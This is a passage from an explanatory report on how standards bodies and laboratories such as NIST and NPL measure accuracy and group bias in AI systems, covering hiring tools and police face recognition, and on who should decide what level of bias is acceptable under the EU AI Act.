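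The word "unwanted" is needed because ISO defines bias as any systematic difference in how a system treats people or things, and a hiring tool is supposed to treat suitable and unsuitable people differently. So somebody has to say which differences are a problem. The published scope mentions the provider, which sells the tool, and the deployer, which uses it, but not the applicants.

Suppose the company specifies that its tool should have equal precision for groups A and B and says nothing about selection rates. On a narrow reading, the gap between 50% and 20% is not unwanted, because the specification does not rule it out. But the scope *includes* unwanted bias defined this way, which leaves room for other kinds, and it places the definition in the context of the AI Act. Article 10 of the Act requires providers to examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to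 discrimination that EU law prohibits, whether or not the provider wants them. The final standard would have to cover those biases to support the Act properly.

Davis and Schmidt note that the European Commission asked the committee for procedures for detecting bias and possible proxy discrimination, which works through information such as a person's school. The Commission later instructed CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise on fundamental rights. Davis and Schmidt still think the work could fail, because a single standard for every kind of high-risk AI could be too vague to help anyone, or too prescriptive for such different systems and for societies that disagree about fairness.

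### "Why fairness cannot be automated"

Even a committee willing to choose a metric would have trouble finding one in EU law. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that European discrimination law deliberately relies on judges to assess each case in context, rather than on a fixed test that a developer could build into software.

Indirect discrimination, the kind most relevant to the hiring tool, happens when an apparently neutral rule puts people from a protected group at a particular disadvantage without a good enough justification. To apply this to groups A and B, a judge would first have to choose whom to compare, perhaps everyone who applied or only those with the necessary qualifications. The judge would then decide whether the disadvantage was large enough and whether the employer was pursuing a legitimate aim by proportionate means.

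A British case shows that a ratio alone may not settle whether a rule is fair. Employees once needed two years in a job before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The European Court of Justice said in 1999 that these figures did not appear to show a considerable difference, but that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time. When the case returned to Britain, most of the House of Lords judges found the gap large enough to need justifying, and the court accepted the government's justification. The women's rate was 89% of the men's, so the American four-fifths rule would not normally have raised a concern.

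*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that computer scientists often leave the moral assumptions behind their fairness metrics unstated, and that EU judges often do the same with their reasoning. A developer therefore can't simply look up which metric matches the law.

Despite their paper's title, Wachter and colleagues want a standard way of presenting the evidence, and they propose a statistic called conditional demographic disparity. It measures whether a group makes up a larger share of the people rejected than of the people accepted, after sorting applicants by some relevant factor. Group B makes up 29% of the hiring tool's picks and 62% of its rejections. But suppose the job needs a driving licence, 600 people in group A and 240 in group B have one, and the tool picks only licence holders. Among licence holders, group B makes up 29% of both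 the picks and the rejections, so the disparity disappears.

Software can do this calculation, but a judge would still have to decide whether the job needs a driving licence. If it doesn't, sorting applicants by licence hides the discrimination.

#### The case for a number anyway

Judging every case in context makes it hard for companies to know in advance whether they comply. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, argue that the Act's lack of quantifiable fairness metrics creates liability risks and could discourage investment. They want industry standards with quantified metrics, yearly self-assessments on a public platform, a certificate from a standards body, and a badge that shows customers a system met the standard.

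Their proposed dashboard would display several metrics side by side and let the user choose which criteria suit the application, but this doesn't resolve the conflict between the metrics. It would also carry a disclaimer that no AI is completely unbiased. This could be a useful way to publish results, but somebody would still have to decide which results were good enough for a certificate of trustworthiness.

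The argument of Wachter and colleagues also does not rule out every numerical threshold. The four-fifths rule has worked for decades alongside case-by-case judgement because failing it leads to further questions rather than an immediate verdict. A European standard could similarly require a company to investigate and explain any ratio below a certain level. The danger is that the presumption of conformity could turn that level into a safe harbour for every company just above it.

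### Disclosure by default

Another answer is for standards to require companies to publish their results so that other people can judge them. *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024) makes this case. Johann Laux wrote it with Wachter and Mittelstadt, so it builds on their earlier argument more than it opposes it.

"Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial ..." considers three things a standards body could do when it meets a hard moral question. It could answer the question itself, but a technical committee has a weak claim to do so. It could look for an existing consensus and write that down, as the paper found one major standards body had usually done. Where no real consensus exists, this produces vague wording, and developers make the decision while the public assumes the standard has dealt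 with it. The paper prefers a third option, "ethical disclosure by default", in which standards set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people closer to the system's use, who have a better claim to decide, get the information they need.

For the hiring tool, the company could simply publish how many suitable and unsuitable people it picked and rejected in each group. Anyone could then calculate all the metrics in this section. The company could no longer report equal precision without revealing its selection rates, and the committee would not have to choose between the metrics.

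Disclosure only helps if somebody with power reads the results. An employer might see that precision is equal for groups A and B and buy the tool. A rejected applicant could see the gap but would not know whether the tool had made a mistake in their own case. A trade union or an equality body could do more with the figures, and a regulator could demand changes if it had the staff to read thousands of reports. Publishing results also does not correct biased labels, and readers may put too much trust in figures that follow an official standard.

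Disclosure also leaves companies uncertain about what is acceptable, which is what Teodorescu and colleagues complained about. But companies already face that uncertainty, and having to publish their results gives them a reason to justify those results before anyone asks.

### What a standard can settle

Definitions are the easiest part to standardise. Researchers sometimes use the same name for different metrics. Teodorescu and colleagues, for example, define equalised odds as equal true positive rates and equal false negative rates. These two rates always add up to 100%, so if one is equal across groups, the other must be too, and the definition leaves out false positives. The hiring tool would pass under this definition but fails under the usual one. A standard can end such confusion without taking a position on what is fair.

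Sample sizes are mostly a matter of statistics. To estimate a miss rate of about 20% to within 5 percentage points, a tester needs roughly 250 suitable people from each group. Only a fifth of group B is suitable, so the tester needs about 1,250 applicants from that group, compared with 500 from group A. A test set that mirrored the population could easily have too few people from a minority. A standard can prevent this by setting a minimum sample size or a maximum margin of error for each group.

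A standard can also require companies to report results by group, give the raw counts and explain who decided which people were suitable. Reporting on combinations of groups is harder, because seven protected characteristics with only two categories each make 128 combinations, and a test on 2,000 people would average about 16 people in each. A standard can specify when a subgroup is too small to report and how to combine it with others. The choice of which combinations justify collecting more data depends partly on who has suffered discrimination, which differs between countries.

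Statistical expertise cannot determine whether it is worse to reject a suitable person from group A or to leave group B with 20% of its applicants selected. It also cannot determine how large a gap an employer may accept, or what would justify it. These choices affect who gets jobs, and who is entitled to make them is a political question. If a legislature decided that miss rates in hiring must not differ by more than 5 percentage points between groups, a standards body could write a good test for that rule.

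## What happens when a standards body runs the tests itself?

Face recognition is the clearest case of standards bodies testing products themselves. NIST in the United States and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in Britain have both found software that makes far more mistakes with some groups than with others. NPL maintains Britain's units of measurement and, unlike ISO or BSI, is mainly a laboratory. Neither NIST nor NPL can make anyone act on its results, and for more than a year British police kept using software they knew to be biased.

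### How NIST tests face recognition

Face recognition software gives a pair of photographs a similarity score. If the score reaches a setting called the match threshold, the software treats them as photographs of the same person. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but causes more false negatives.

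Face recognition software does two main jobs. Verification compares one photograph with another, as when a passport gate checks that a traveller is the passport's owner. Identification searches a database for a face, as when police have a picture of an unknown suspect. A false negative at the gate usually means the traveller has to try again, but a false positive in a police search can make an innocent person a suspect.

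Developers send NIST finished software, and NIST runs it, without retraining or adjusting it, on government photographs that the developers never see. NIST then publishes the results under the developers' names, which they agree to when they take part. A company therefore can't prepare its software for the particular photographs in the test or keep a bad score private.

### The 2019 study

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and US border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the rest, they used country of birth as a rough substitute for race and limited the comparison to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

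Many academic studies adjust the match threshold until false positive rates are equal, then compare false negatives. This hides differences in false positives. Grother and colleagues used one threshold for everybody, as nearly all real systems do, and reported both kinds of error.

False positive rates differed most between groups, often by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the immigration photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men with most algorithms, and children and elderly people had more than middle-aged adults. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three and depended more on the quality of the photograph.

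Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that the faces in a developer's training data matter, though the study did not investigate causes.

The study reported results for each algorithm rather than averaging them, because most organisations use only one. Some identification algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia, had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that such results cast doubt on whether the technology is inherently biased. The results do show that developers can avoid large differences, but the public benefits only if organisations buy the right algorithm and set it up properly.

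Grother and colleagues also warned readers not to confuse face recognition with software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, which the well-known 2018 audit Gender Shades had tested.

### The programme since then

NIST still tests new algorithms, in a programme now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). *FRTE Demographics*, a NIST page with tables last updated in March 2025, describes how NIST compares them. NIST sets each algorithm's match threshold so that the algorithm wrongly matches 3 in every 100,000 pairs of different people overall. It then measures the rate of wrong matches in each of 50 groups, one for every combination of five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes, and divides the highest rate by the lowest.

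The two people in each pair have the same sex, age group and region of birth, which makes the test much harder than one that pairs strangers at random. Grother and colleagues cite a government study in which pairing people of the same age, sex and race raised the false positive rate about a hundredfold.

To see why such small rates matter, suppose an algorithm wrongly matches 1 in a million pairs in its best group and 1 in 10,000 in its worst. Neither figure would worry many people at a passport gate. But if police search 10,000 photographs of people from the same group as the suspect, and the suspect isn't among them, the chance of at least one false match is about 1% for the best group and 63% for the worst. (This assumes that the software makes 10,000 separate comparisons, which not all identification software does.)

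The worst-to-best ratio can be very large when the best rate is close to zero. NIST therefore also compares the worst rate with the average and reports several other measures, including the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. An algorithm can rank well on one measure and badly on another, and NIST leaves readers to decide which measure matters.

The programme has recorded large improvements in accuracy. In a talk, Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, but one from 2024 and one from 2025 gave scores that fewer than 1 in 2 million pairs of different people would reach.

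Differences between groups have narrowed for some developers too. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports on Cognitec, which supplied Britain's national police search tool. In NIST's tests, Cognitec's 2024 version had a lower false match rate than its 2018 version for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors.

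It is hard to tell how much of this progress came from NIST's publicity and how much from general improvements in the technology. In 2019 Grother and colleagues wrote that developers mainly wanted to reduce false negatives across the whole population. NIST planned to start reporting results in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates, and its tables now rank algorithms by how evenly they treat certain groups.

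### Why the size of a test matters

A test that finds no errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is small, this chance falls to 5% at about *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. That value is the 95% upper bound, the highest error rate still plausible. This is why, in the earlier calculation for driverless cars, ruling out one death per 100 million miles took about 300 million miles without a death.

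A laboratory needs about 300,000 independent trials without an error to show that an error rate is below 1 in 100,000. To show this separately for each of NIST's 50 groups, it would need about 15 million. A company with a few thousand test photographs can't do either, even if it tests honestly.

The trials also have to be independent. Ten photographs of one person are less useful than one photograph each of ten people, because an unusual face may cause the same mistake every time. The millions of people in NIST's data are therefore a bigger advantage than the millions of photographs.

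### Britain's tests of police software

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database (PND) for the face of an unknown suspect. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned NPL to test the Cognitec software used for these searches. Police run around 25,000 of them a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test.

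The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. The laboratory searched for them in a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, black and white men and women. The volunteer's photograph was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914. The method followed two ISO/IEC standards on biometric testing.

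When NPL set no match threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, it also suggests somebody when the right person isn't in the database. The table shows the results at five settings. The false positive columns give the share of searches that returned at least one wrong person when the right person wasn't in the database.

| Match threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
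|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The worst problem was the false positive rate for black women, which results by ethnicity alone would not have shown. At a threshold of 0.8, it was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for black men. The rate also varied by age, at 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

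The rate for white women at the same setting was 0.1%, so the software falsely matched black women about 100 times as often. The gap is much too large to be due to chance, but the figure of 100 is very uncertain. The standard error for white women was as large as the rate, as would be expected if a single volunteer had caused all the false matches.

At a setting of 0.9 the false positives disappeared, but the rate of false negatives still differed between groups. The software found 98% of Asian people who were in the database, 91% of white people and 87% of black people. No setting in the table gave all groups equal rates of both kinds of error.

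In these searches, a false match can harm the person whose custody photograph the software wrongly suggests. That person is usually from the same group as the suspect, so each group's share of false matches also depends on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.7, black women would make up 37% of the top false matches if police searched equally often for each of the six groups. If the searches reflected arrest figures, which include far more white men, that share would fall to 9%. NPL concluded that the mix of people searched for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

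#### When is a system "equitable"?

NPL decides whether a system is "equitable" without setting a maximum difference between groups. A system qualifies if the groups' results are the same, if the differences are not statistically significant, or if they make no practical difference to the people affected.

Under the second criterion, a smaller test can make a system look more equitable, because the fewer people a laboratory tests, the less likely it is that a real difference will be statistically significant. At a threshold of 0.85, for instance, the false positive rate was 1.2% for black women and zero for white women, but NPL considered the differences at that setting too small to assess as significant. Requiring the laboratory to show that any difference was below a stated limit would instead reward larger tests.

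### What the police and the Home Office did

The Home Office published NPL's report on 4 December 2025, but police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that between those dates, after an NPL review, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered forces to raise the match threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

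NPL's figures don't show whether the complaint was justified. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 lowered the rate of correct matches in the test by only 8 percentage points, so most of the leads that police lost may have been false. But police often search with blurred security camera images, and correct matches on such images may also score too low to pass a higher threshold. Somebody would have to follow up a sample of the lost leads to find out.

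The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists which threshold they now used. But the Home Office's summary states that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In NPL's test, it did so only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where false positive rates differed widely between groups.

The police had not recorded any wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they questioned because of a false match. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, criticised the police for using the technology without adequate safeguards. The ICO, the data protection regulator, had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police but learned of the bias only a week before it published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*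 (2025).

The Home Office pointed out that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both review every potential match and look for other evidence. The police reissued training and guidance to remind operators of this, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate for an inspection. The inspectorate reported in November 2026, according to a Guardian story that Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises. The human check was weaker than the Home Office had suggested. The inspectors found that some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead and not evidence, and that some didn't make enough further enquiries before acting on one. They also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

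The government now plans to change the law. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises new safeguards and an independent watchdog. These changes could give a body outside the police the power that NPL lacks.

#### The replacement

The Home Office also bought a new algorithm from Idemia, and NPL tested it on the same volunteers. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a range of match thresholds at which the software made no mistakes. It found the right person in all 3,513 searches where that was possible and suggested nobody in the other 3,914.

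This is an excellent result, but by the 3/*n* rule, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.08%, or about 1 in 1,300, even if all 3,914 searches were independent. They weren't, because they used repeated photographs of the same 401 people. Counting each person once raises the upper bound to about 0.75% overall and about 5% for the 60 black women.

The police database also contains about 100 times as many photographs as NPL's, and a larger database usually gives the software more chances to make a false match. Computer Weekly reported that when NPL tested NEC software for two police forces in 2023, the software, at its recommended setting, falsely matched 1 in 60,000 people with a list of 1,000 faces and 1 in 6,000 with a list of 10,000. Grother and colleagues found some identification algorithms whose false positive rates barely changed with database size, but NPL tested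 Idemia's software with only one size.

Differences between groups appeared when NPL lowered the threshold until 5% of searches produced false positives. The rate was then 9.1% for black women and 3.2% for white women, though the differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant. The settings therefore matter even with a much better algorithm. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025), on the replacement, says NPL's evidence will inform the settings and the service will monitor fairness in use.

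### When two laboratories disagree

Essex Police uses live face recognition, which scans passers-by for people on a watchlist. It commissioned tests of the software from the University of Cambridge and NPL. Its *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that, in both tests, the software was better at recognising black men on the watchlist than any other group. The difference was statistically significant in the Cambridge study but not in NPL's.

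Essex received the Cambridge results first and paused its use of the system. After NPL reported three months later, the force took advice from the police's chief scientific adviser and a local ethics committee. It then resumed use with a match threshold of 55, at which NPL had found no statistically significant differences.

Neither study found that the software flagged too many people who weren't on the watchlist. The dispute was about people the police did want to find. Software that recognises a wanted black man more often than a wanted white man helps police catch the black man, but leaves white suspects more likely to walk past unnoticed. Neither laboratory could measure whether this is unfair, or to whom.

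Essex mentions a national requirement of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces. This is a pass mark, but as Essex describes the requirement, it limits the overall rate of false alerts, not how they are distributed among groups. Suppose a camera scans 20,000 people, 1,000 of them from one minority, and makes 19 false alerts. The system meets the requirement even if all 19 are for people from that minority, which would mean it wrongly flagged almost 2% of those 1,000 people.

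### NIST's tests of other AI

NIST is trying to apply the approach it developed for face recognition more widely. Its AI Technology Evaluation, which opened in July 2026, keeps its test data away from developers. A model that has seen a test's questions in training may score well only because it remembers the answers. Every model gets the same data and scoring, so developers can compare their results.

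The first three tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page. All three test vision-language models, which can answer questions about images. None is a fairness test, though NIST plans to add more tasks.

CAISSI, NIST's centre for testing advanced models, itself chooses some of the models it evaluates. It could test DeepSeek V4 Pro without the Chinese developer's help because anyone can download the model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) dates from May, before the centre was renamed. It found that the model was about eight months behind the best models on tests of hacking, coding, science, reasoning and mathematics, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026). An earlier evaluation of DeepSeek models, in 2025, also covered cost, security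 and censorship. It used both public benchmarks and private ones that the centre had helped to build.

None of these headline categories compares how a model treats different groups of people. A censorship test can show whether a model repeats a government's political line, but not whether it gives equally good advice to men and women or scores job applications fairly.

DeepSeek did not choose CAISI as its tester and could not stop it from publishing, so in that sense the scrutiny was more independent than NIST's face recognition tests, which developers enter voluntarily. But CAISI is also charged with promoting American interests. Its NIST page lists among its tasks guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad and ensuring American dominance of international standards. When NIST announced the 2025 results, the Commerce Secretary said they made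 it clear that "American AI dominates". This doesn't mean that the scores are wrong, but it gives outsiders a good reason to want the test questions and methods, which are harder to publish when a test must stay secret to remain valid.

CAISI has also tried to improve how laboratories report scores. In a 2026 publication described on NIST's website, the centre warns that common methods can lead laboratories to confuse different kinds of performance or understate uncertainty. For example, a model's score on 200 particular questions is a different measure from the score it would get on all questions of that kind, which is usually what a buyer wants to know.

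### What the tests leave out

NIST's 2019 study used no surveillance video or pictures from the internet. Most of its photographs were good portraits, though those from border crossings were worse. NPL's volunteers stood close to the camera, with their eyes open and faces in focus. But the inspectors who visited British police forces found officers searching with blurred pictures and pictures containing several faces. NPL warns that similarity scores change with image quality, so a match threshold that works perfectly in the laboratory may need adjusting for security camera footage.

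A test can also cover a different version of the software from the one in use. NIST receives prototypes that may never become products, and customers can keep old products for years. The British police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software while the company was selling version 5.9, according to Biometric Update. A buyer who looked up Cognitec's latest NIST results would have seen results for a better algorithm than the one the police were using. Grother and colleagues therefore advise organisations to test their own software on their own images.

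Because NIST's face recognition programme is voluntary, a developer who expects a poor result can stay out. A large customer could close this gap by refusing to buy software that NIST hasn't tested. In Britain, the Home Office decided to commission NPL's test, and the public learned the results over a year after police chiefs did.

Neither laboratory tested the officers who review the matches. Some police systems have no match threshold and always return a fixed number of faces, perhaps 50, for a person to look through. The identification then depends on that person's judgment. Grother and colleagues cite research showing that people are often poor at comparing unfamiliar faces and that their accuracy can vary with race and sex.

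NIST doesn't say how large a difference between groups is acceptable. In 2019 Grother and colleagues wrote that the tolerable difference had "never been formally specified in any biometric application". They suggested that any standard setting a limit should consider how the software's mistakes affect people. The limit for unlocking a phone could then differ from the limit for a police search. Even if such a standard existed, NIST could only report that a product had failed it, not ban the product.

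## What is the case for giving this work to standards bodies?

Somebody has to decide how to test AI systems and which results are good enough. The best case for giving this work to standards bodies is that anyone else would do it worse. This argument is fairly convincing for methods of measuring accuracy and safety, but much less so for deciding how much inequality in a system's results is acceptable.

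### The second-best argument

An ideal system for governing AI would answer to the public, draw on expert knowledge, adapt quickly and cost little to enforce. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that no institution can do all of this, because the aims conflict. Public consultation, for example, makes a rule more accountable but slower to write. They therefore compare real institutions with each other and choose a "second-best": voluntary consensus standards, which interested parties agree on together and companies can adopt or ignore. Their argument has four steps:

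1. Companies need detailed specifications, because a principle such as fairness doesn't tell an engineer what to build or an auditor what to check.
2. Regulators are badly placed to write them. They know less than developers, and if they choose a poor method, the law forces everyone to use it until they change it.
3. Regulators could instead set a target and let companies decide how to reach it, as they do with air pollution. But the risks of AI are hard to reduce to simple measurements.
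4. Voluntary standards can compete, so companies can try several and keep the ones that work. The government enforces promises, prevents unfair competition and threatens to regulate if the standards are too weak.

The third step also counts against standards bodies. If a regulator can't find a sensible number for acceptable bias, a committee of engineers will have the same difficulty.

The fourth step relies on precedents, mostly from computer networks. In the 1980s ISO planned a full set of network standards in advance, with the support of many governments, but the result was too complicated. The protocols of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group of engineers that wanted working software before approving a standard, were adopted instead. When Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, found the IETF too slow, he and other browser developers founded the World Wide Web Consortium.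 Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth as the way to connect devices to local networks because it was faster and had a longer range. The main example of government failure is the Clipper Chip, an American encryption system from the 1990s with built-in access for law enforcement. A researcher found serious security flaws in it, few people adopted it, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

Most of these standards make products work together. A laptop maker that ignored Wi-Fi would lose customers, but a screening tool works just as well for the employer if it doesn't meet a bias standard. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, point out that companies usually need outside pressure to adopt standards that protect other people. Mueller and Yoo concede that a bias standard may bring a company no immediate profit. They expect companies to adopt one anyway, to avoid new regulation,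 lawsuits under existing laws and public criticism.

That pressure is stronger for safety than for fairness. A driverless car crash is public and expensive for the maker, but rejected applicants seldom learn that software made a mistake. The threat of regulation has also weakened. Colorado repealed a legal duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination before the duty took effect, and the EU has postponed its rules for hiring tools.

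Another problem with the precedents is that the failed network standards came from ISO, which now publishes many of the AI standards. JTC 21, the European committee, also works more like ISO did then than like the IETF, since it is writing standards at a government's request and before anyone has much experience of what works. Mueller and Yoo themselves criticise ISO and IEC for letting independent experts take part only through national bodies, and for charging 199 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42001. Their argument supports more open standards bodies than the ones governments are relying on.

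### Expertise and speed

Developers often see new kinds of failure first, and governments struggle to hire people who understand them. Mueller and Yoo cite private-sector salaries of up to $800,000 for people who have just finished a PhD in AI. For accuracy and safety, this is a good reason to involve industry engineers, who know from experience what a test should include, such as whether a car's sensors work in heavy rain.

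The engineers on standards committees have no special knowledge of how much inequality is acceptable. Before the AI Act was final, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wrote that standards bodies "seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy" to interpret human rights law, though it called its own research inconclusive. Mueller and Yoo partly agree. They accept that a benchmark for bias involves a judgement about how much risk of discrimination is tolerable, so they want civil society groups on the committees.

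Mueller and Yoo also argue that standards bodies can keep up with technology better than legislators. EU officials spent over a year on a draft AI Act that assumed each system would have a particular use, and legislators had to overhaul it after ChatGPT came out. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Within months, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that reportedly matched advanced Western ones with far less computing power. The California example shows how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated, but the same threshold in a technical standard would have had the same problem.

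Standards bodies have not been faster in practice. ISO standards take between 18 and 36 months, according to Roberts and Ziosi. JTC 21 needed about 38 months to get from the European Commission's first request to the publication of EN 18286, its quality management standard. The AI Act took about as long, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its adoption in June 2024. (The comparison is slightly unfair to JTC 21, because the Act was still changing when the committee received its request.)

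### Comparable results, international reach and legal certainty

Common methods let buyers and regulators compare products. Many AI companies publish model cards, which describe a model's test results and known limitations, but Mueller and Yoo note that the contents vary widely between companies. A common format would help with accuracy, safety and fairness. If two companies report error rates by group in the same way, an employer can compare their tools even if nobody has agreed on how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Government laboratories can also supply common methods, as NIST does for face recognition, so this is only partly an argument for standards bodies.

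An international standard also lets a company build one product instead of adapting it for every country. World Trade Organization rules encourage governments to base technical regulations on international standards, though with broad exceptions. Mueller and Yoo admit that AI needs worldwide agreement less than the internet did, because a system can meet one country's rules without affecting systems elsewhere.

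The international reach of standards bodies is a better argument for having them measure accuracy than for having them limit unfairness. A method for counting missed melanomas can be the same in Brazil and Japan, but discrimination laws differ between countries. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that deploying a standard based on America's four-fifths rule would be illegal in Britain. The interviewee probably meant software that favours some applicants to reach the rule's ratio, since calculating the ratio is not illegal.

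Legal certainty is an argument for using standards to address accuracy, safety and fairness. The European Commission says that harmonised standards will give companies a clear path to compliance and reduce the risk of legal challenges. But the presumption of conformity makes bad products harder to challenge, even when the standard sets no limit on errors or unequal results. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* warns that relying on harmonised standards and self-assessment could shift regulatory power to private actors, and calls for independent audits of high-risk systems.

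### If nobody writes the test

The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone gives another reason for standards in Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*. If a law requires a system to be accurate and fair but no public body specifies what that means, the provider has to decide. It chooses a measure, tests its system and writes down why the result is good enough. If someone later complains, the court or regulator has little else to compare the system with, so the provider's document can become the working definition of what the law requires. The provider risks having a court reject its definition, but it has the advantage of writing the first one.

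Cofone's main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning system to score applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. When the system selected parents, officials suspended their payments and investigated them. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the system gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores, and that the officials using it couldn't see what had produced a score. The authority also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for the operation, which gave it a reason to accuse people. Parents who had merely forgotten a signature had to repay large sums. According to Cofone, the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

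Cofone argues that there was no published standard for acceptable error rates or human review, so there was no external check to force a correction. A limit on false accusations might have helped, but only if somebody had measured them properly. The tax authority labelled parents as fraudsters for small administrative errors, so a test that treated its records as correct would probably have counted many of the false accusations as successes.

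The tax authority was also breaking existing law. The Dutch data protection regulator found that the authority should have removed data on dual nationality in 2014 but still held it for over 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The regulator later fined the authority €2.75 million, IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports. A clearer specification would not have been enough unless somebody enforced it in time. Amnesty International describes the oversight as fragmented and says the authority long kept the system's workings from the public. It also blames harsh rules and rigid interpretations of the law, which no software standard would have changed.

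Cofone makes a good argument for a public specification on both accuracy and fairness, but it doesn't favour standards bodies in particular. Federal agencies wrote the article's own example of a useful specification, the 1978 US hiring guidelines. Cofone also proposes testing any rule or standard by whether a regulator can use it to judge a provider against something other than the provider's own choices. A standard that requires a company to choose a suitable metric and explain the choice fails this test, whoever writes it.

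### What companies gain and pay

For *European AI Standards* (2025), Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 organisations about the standards for the AI Act. The organisations had between 5 and 4,000 employees and included the language model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing.

Established companies in healthcare and legal software thought that regulation could increase customers' trust. Financial technology companies hoped that standards would clarify areas such as customer identity checks. Many companies also wanted to know what evidence the authorities would accept, especially on bias and robustness. One manufacturer could document how it had developed its AI but didn't know which methods of checking its performance the authorities would accept. A standard would help such companies with both accuracy and fairness, but only if it was specific.

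The companies expected compliance to be expensive. AI providers estimated about €100,000 a year for specialist staff, plus 10–20% of the founders' or managers' time. Legal software companies put the total at €200,000 to €300,000 a year, and one medical technology company expected certification alone to cost over €200,000. Most interviewees said a single standard typically took 12 months to implement, and JTC 21 was then planning about 35 documents. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the study on an OECD website, says annual costs for small and medium-sized companies start at about €200,000.

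Spending €200,000 a year costs a company with 20 employees €10,000 per employee. A company with 4,000 employees could spend ten times as much, and it would cost only €500 per employee. Small companies can least afford to work out for themselves what the law requires, so a short, clear standard helps them most, though they are also hurt most if the standard is long.

These figures are forecasts by companies with an interest in lighter rules. They also include the cost of complying with the Act, so they don't show how much the standards add. Standards might save money, since Kilian and colleagues expect companies without them to rely on costly expert opinions. Kilian runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI, and the study came from the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, which is linked to a venture capital firm. The study recommended postponing the Act's deadlines, and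 legislators have since done so.

### Settled and unsettled problems

Roberts and Ziosi take a middle position. They interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, including people from standards bodies, rival organisations, governments and companies. Their case study was bias in large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

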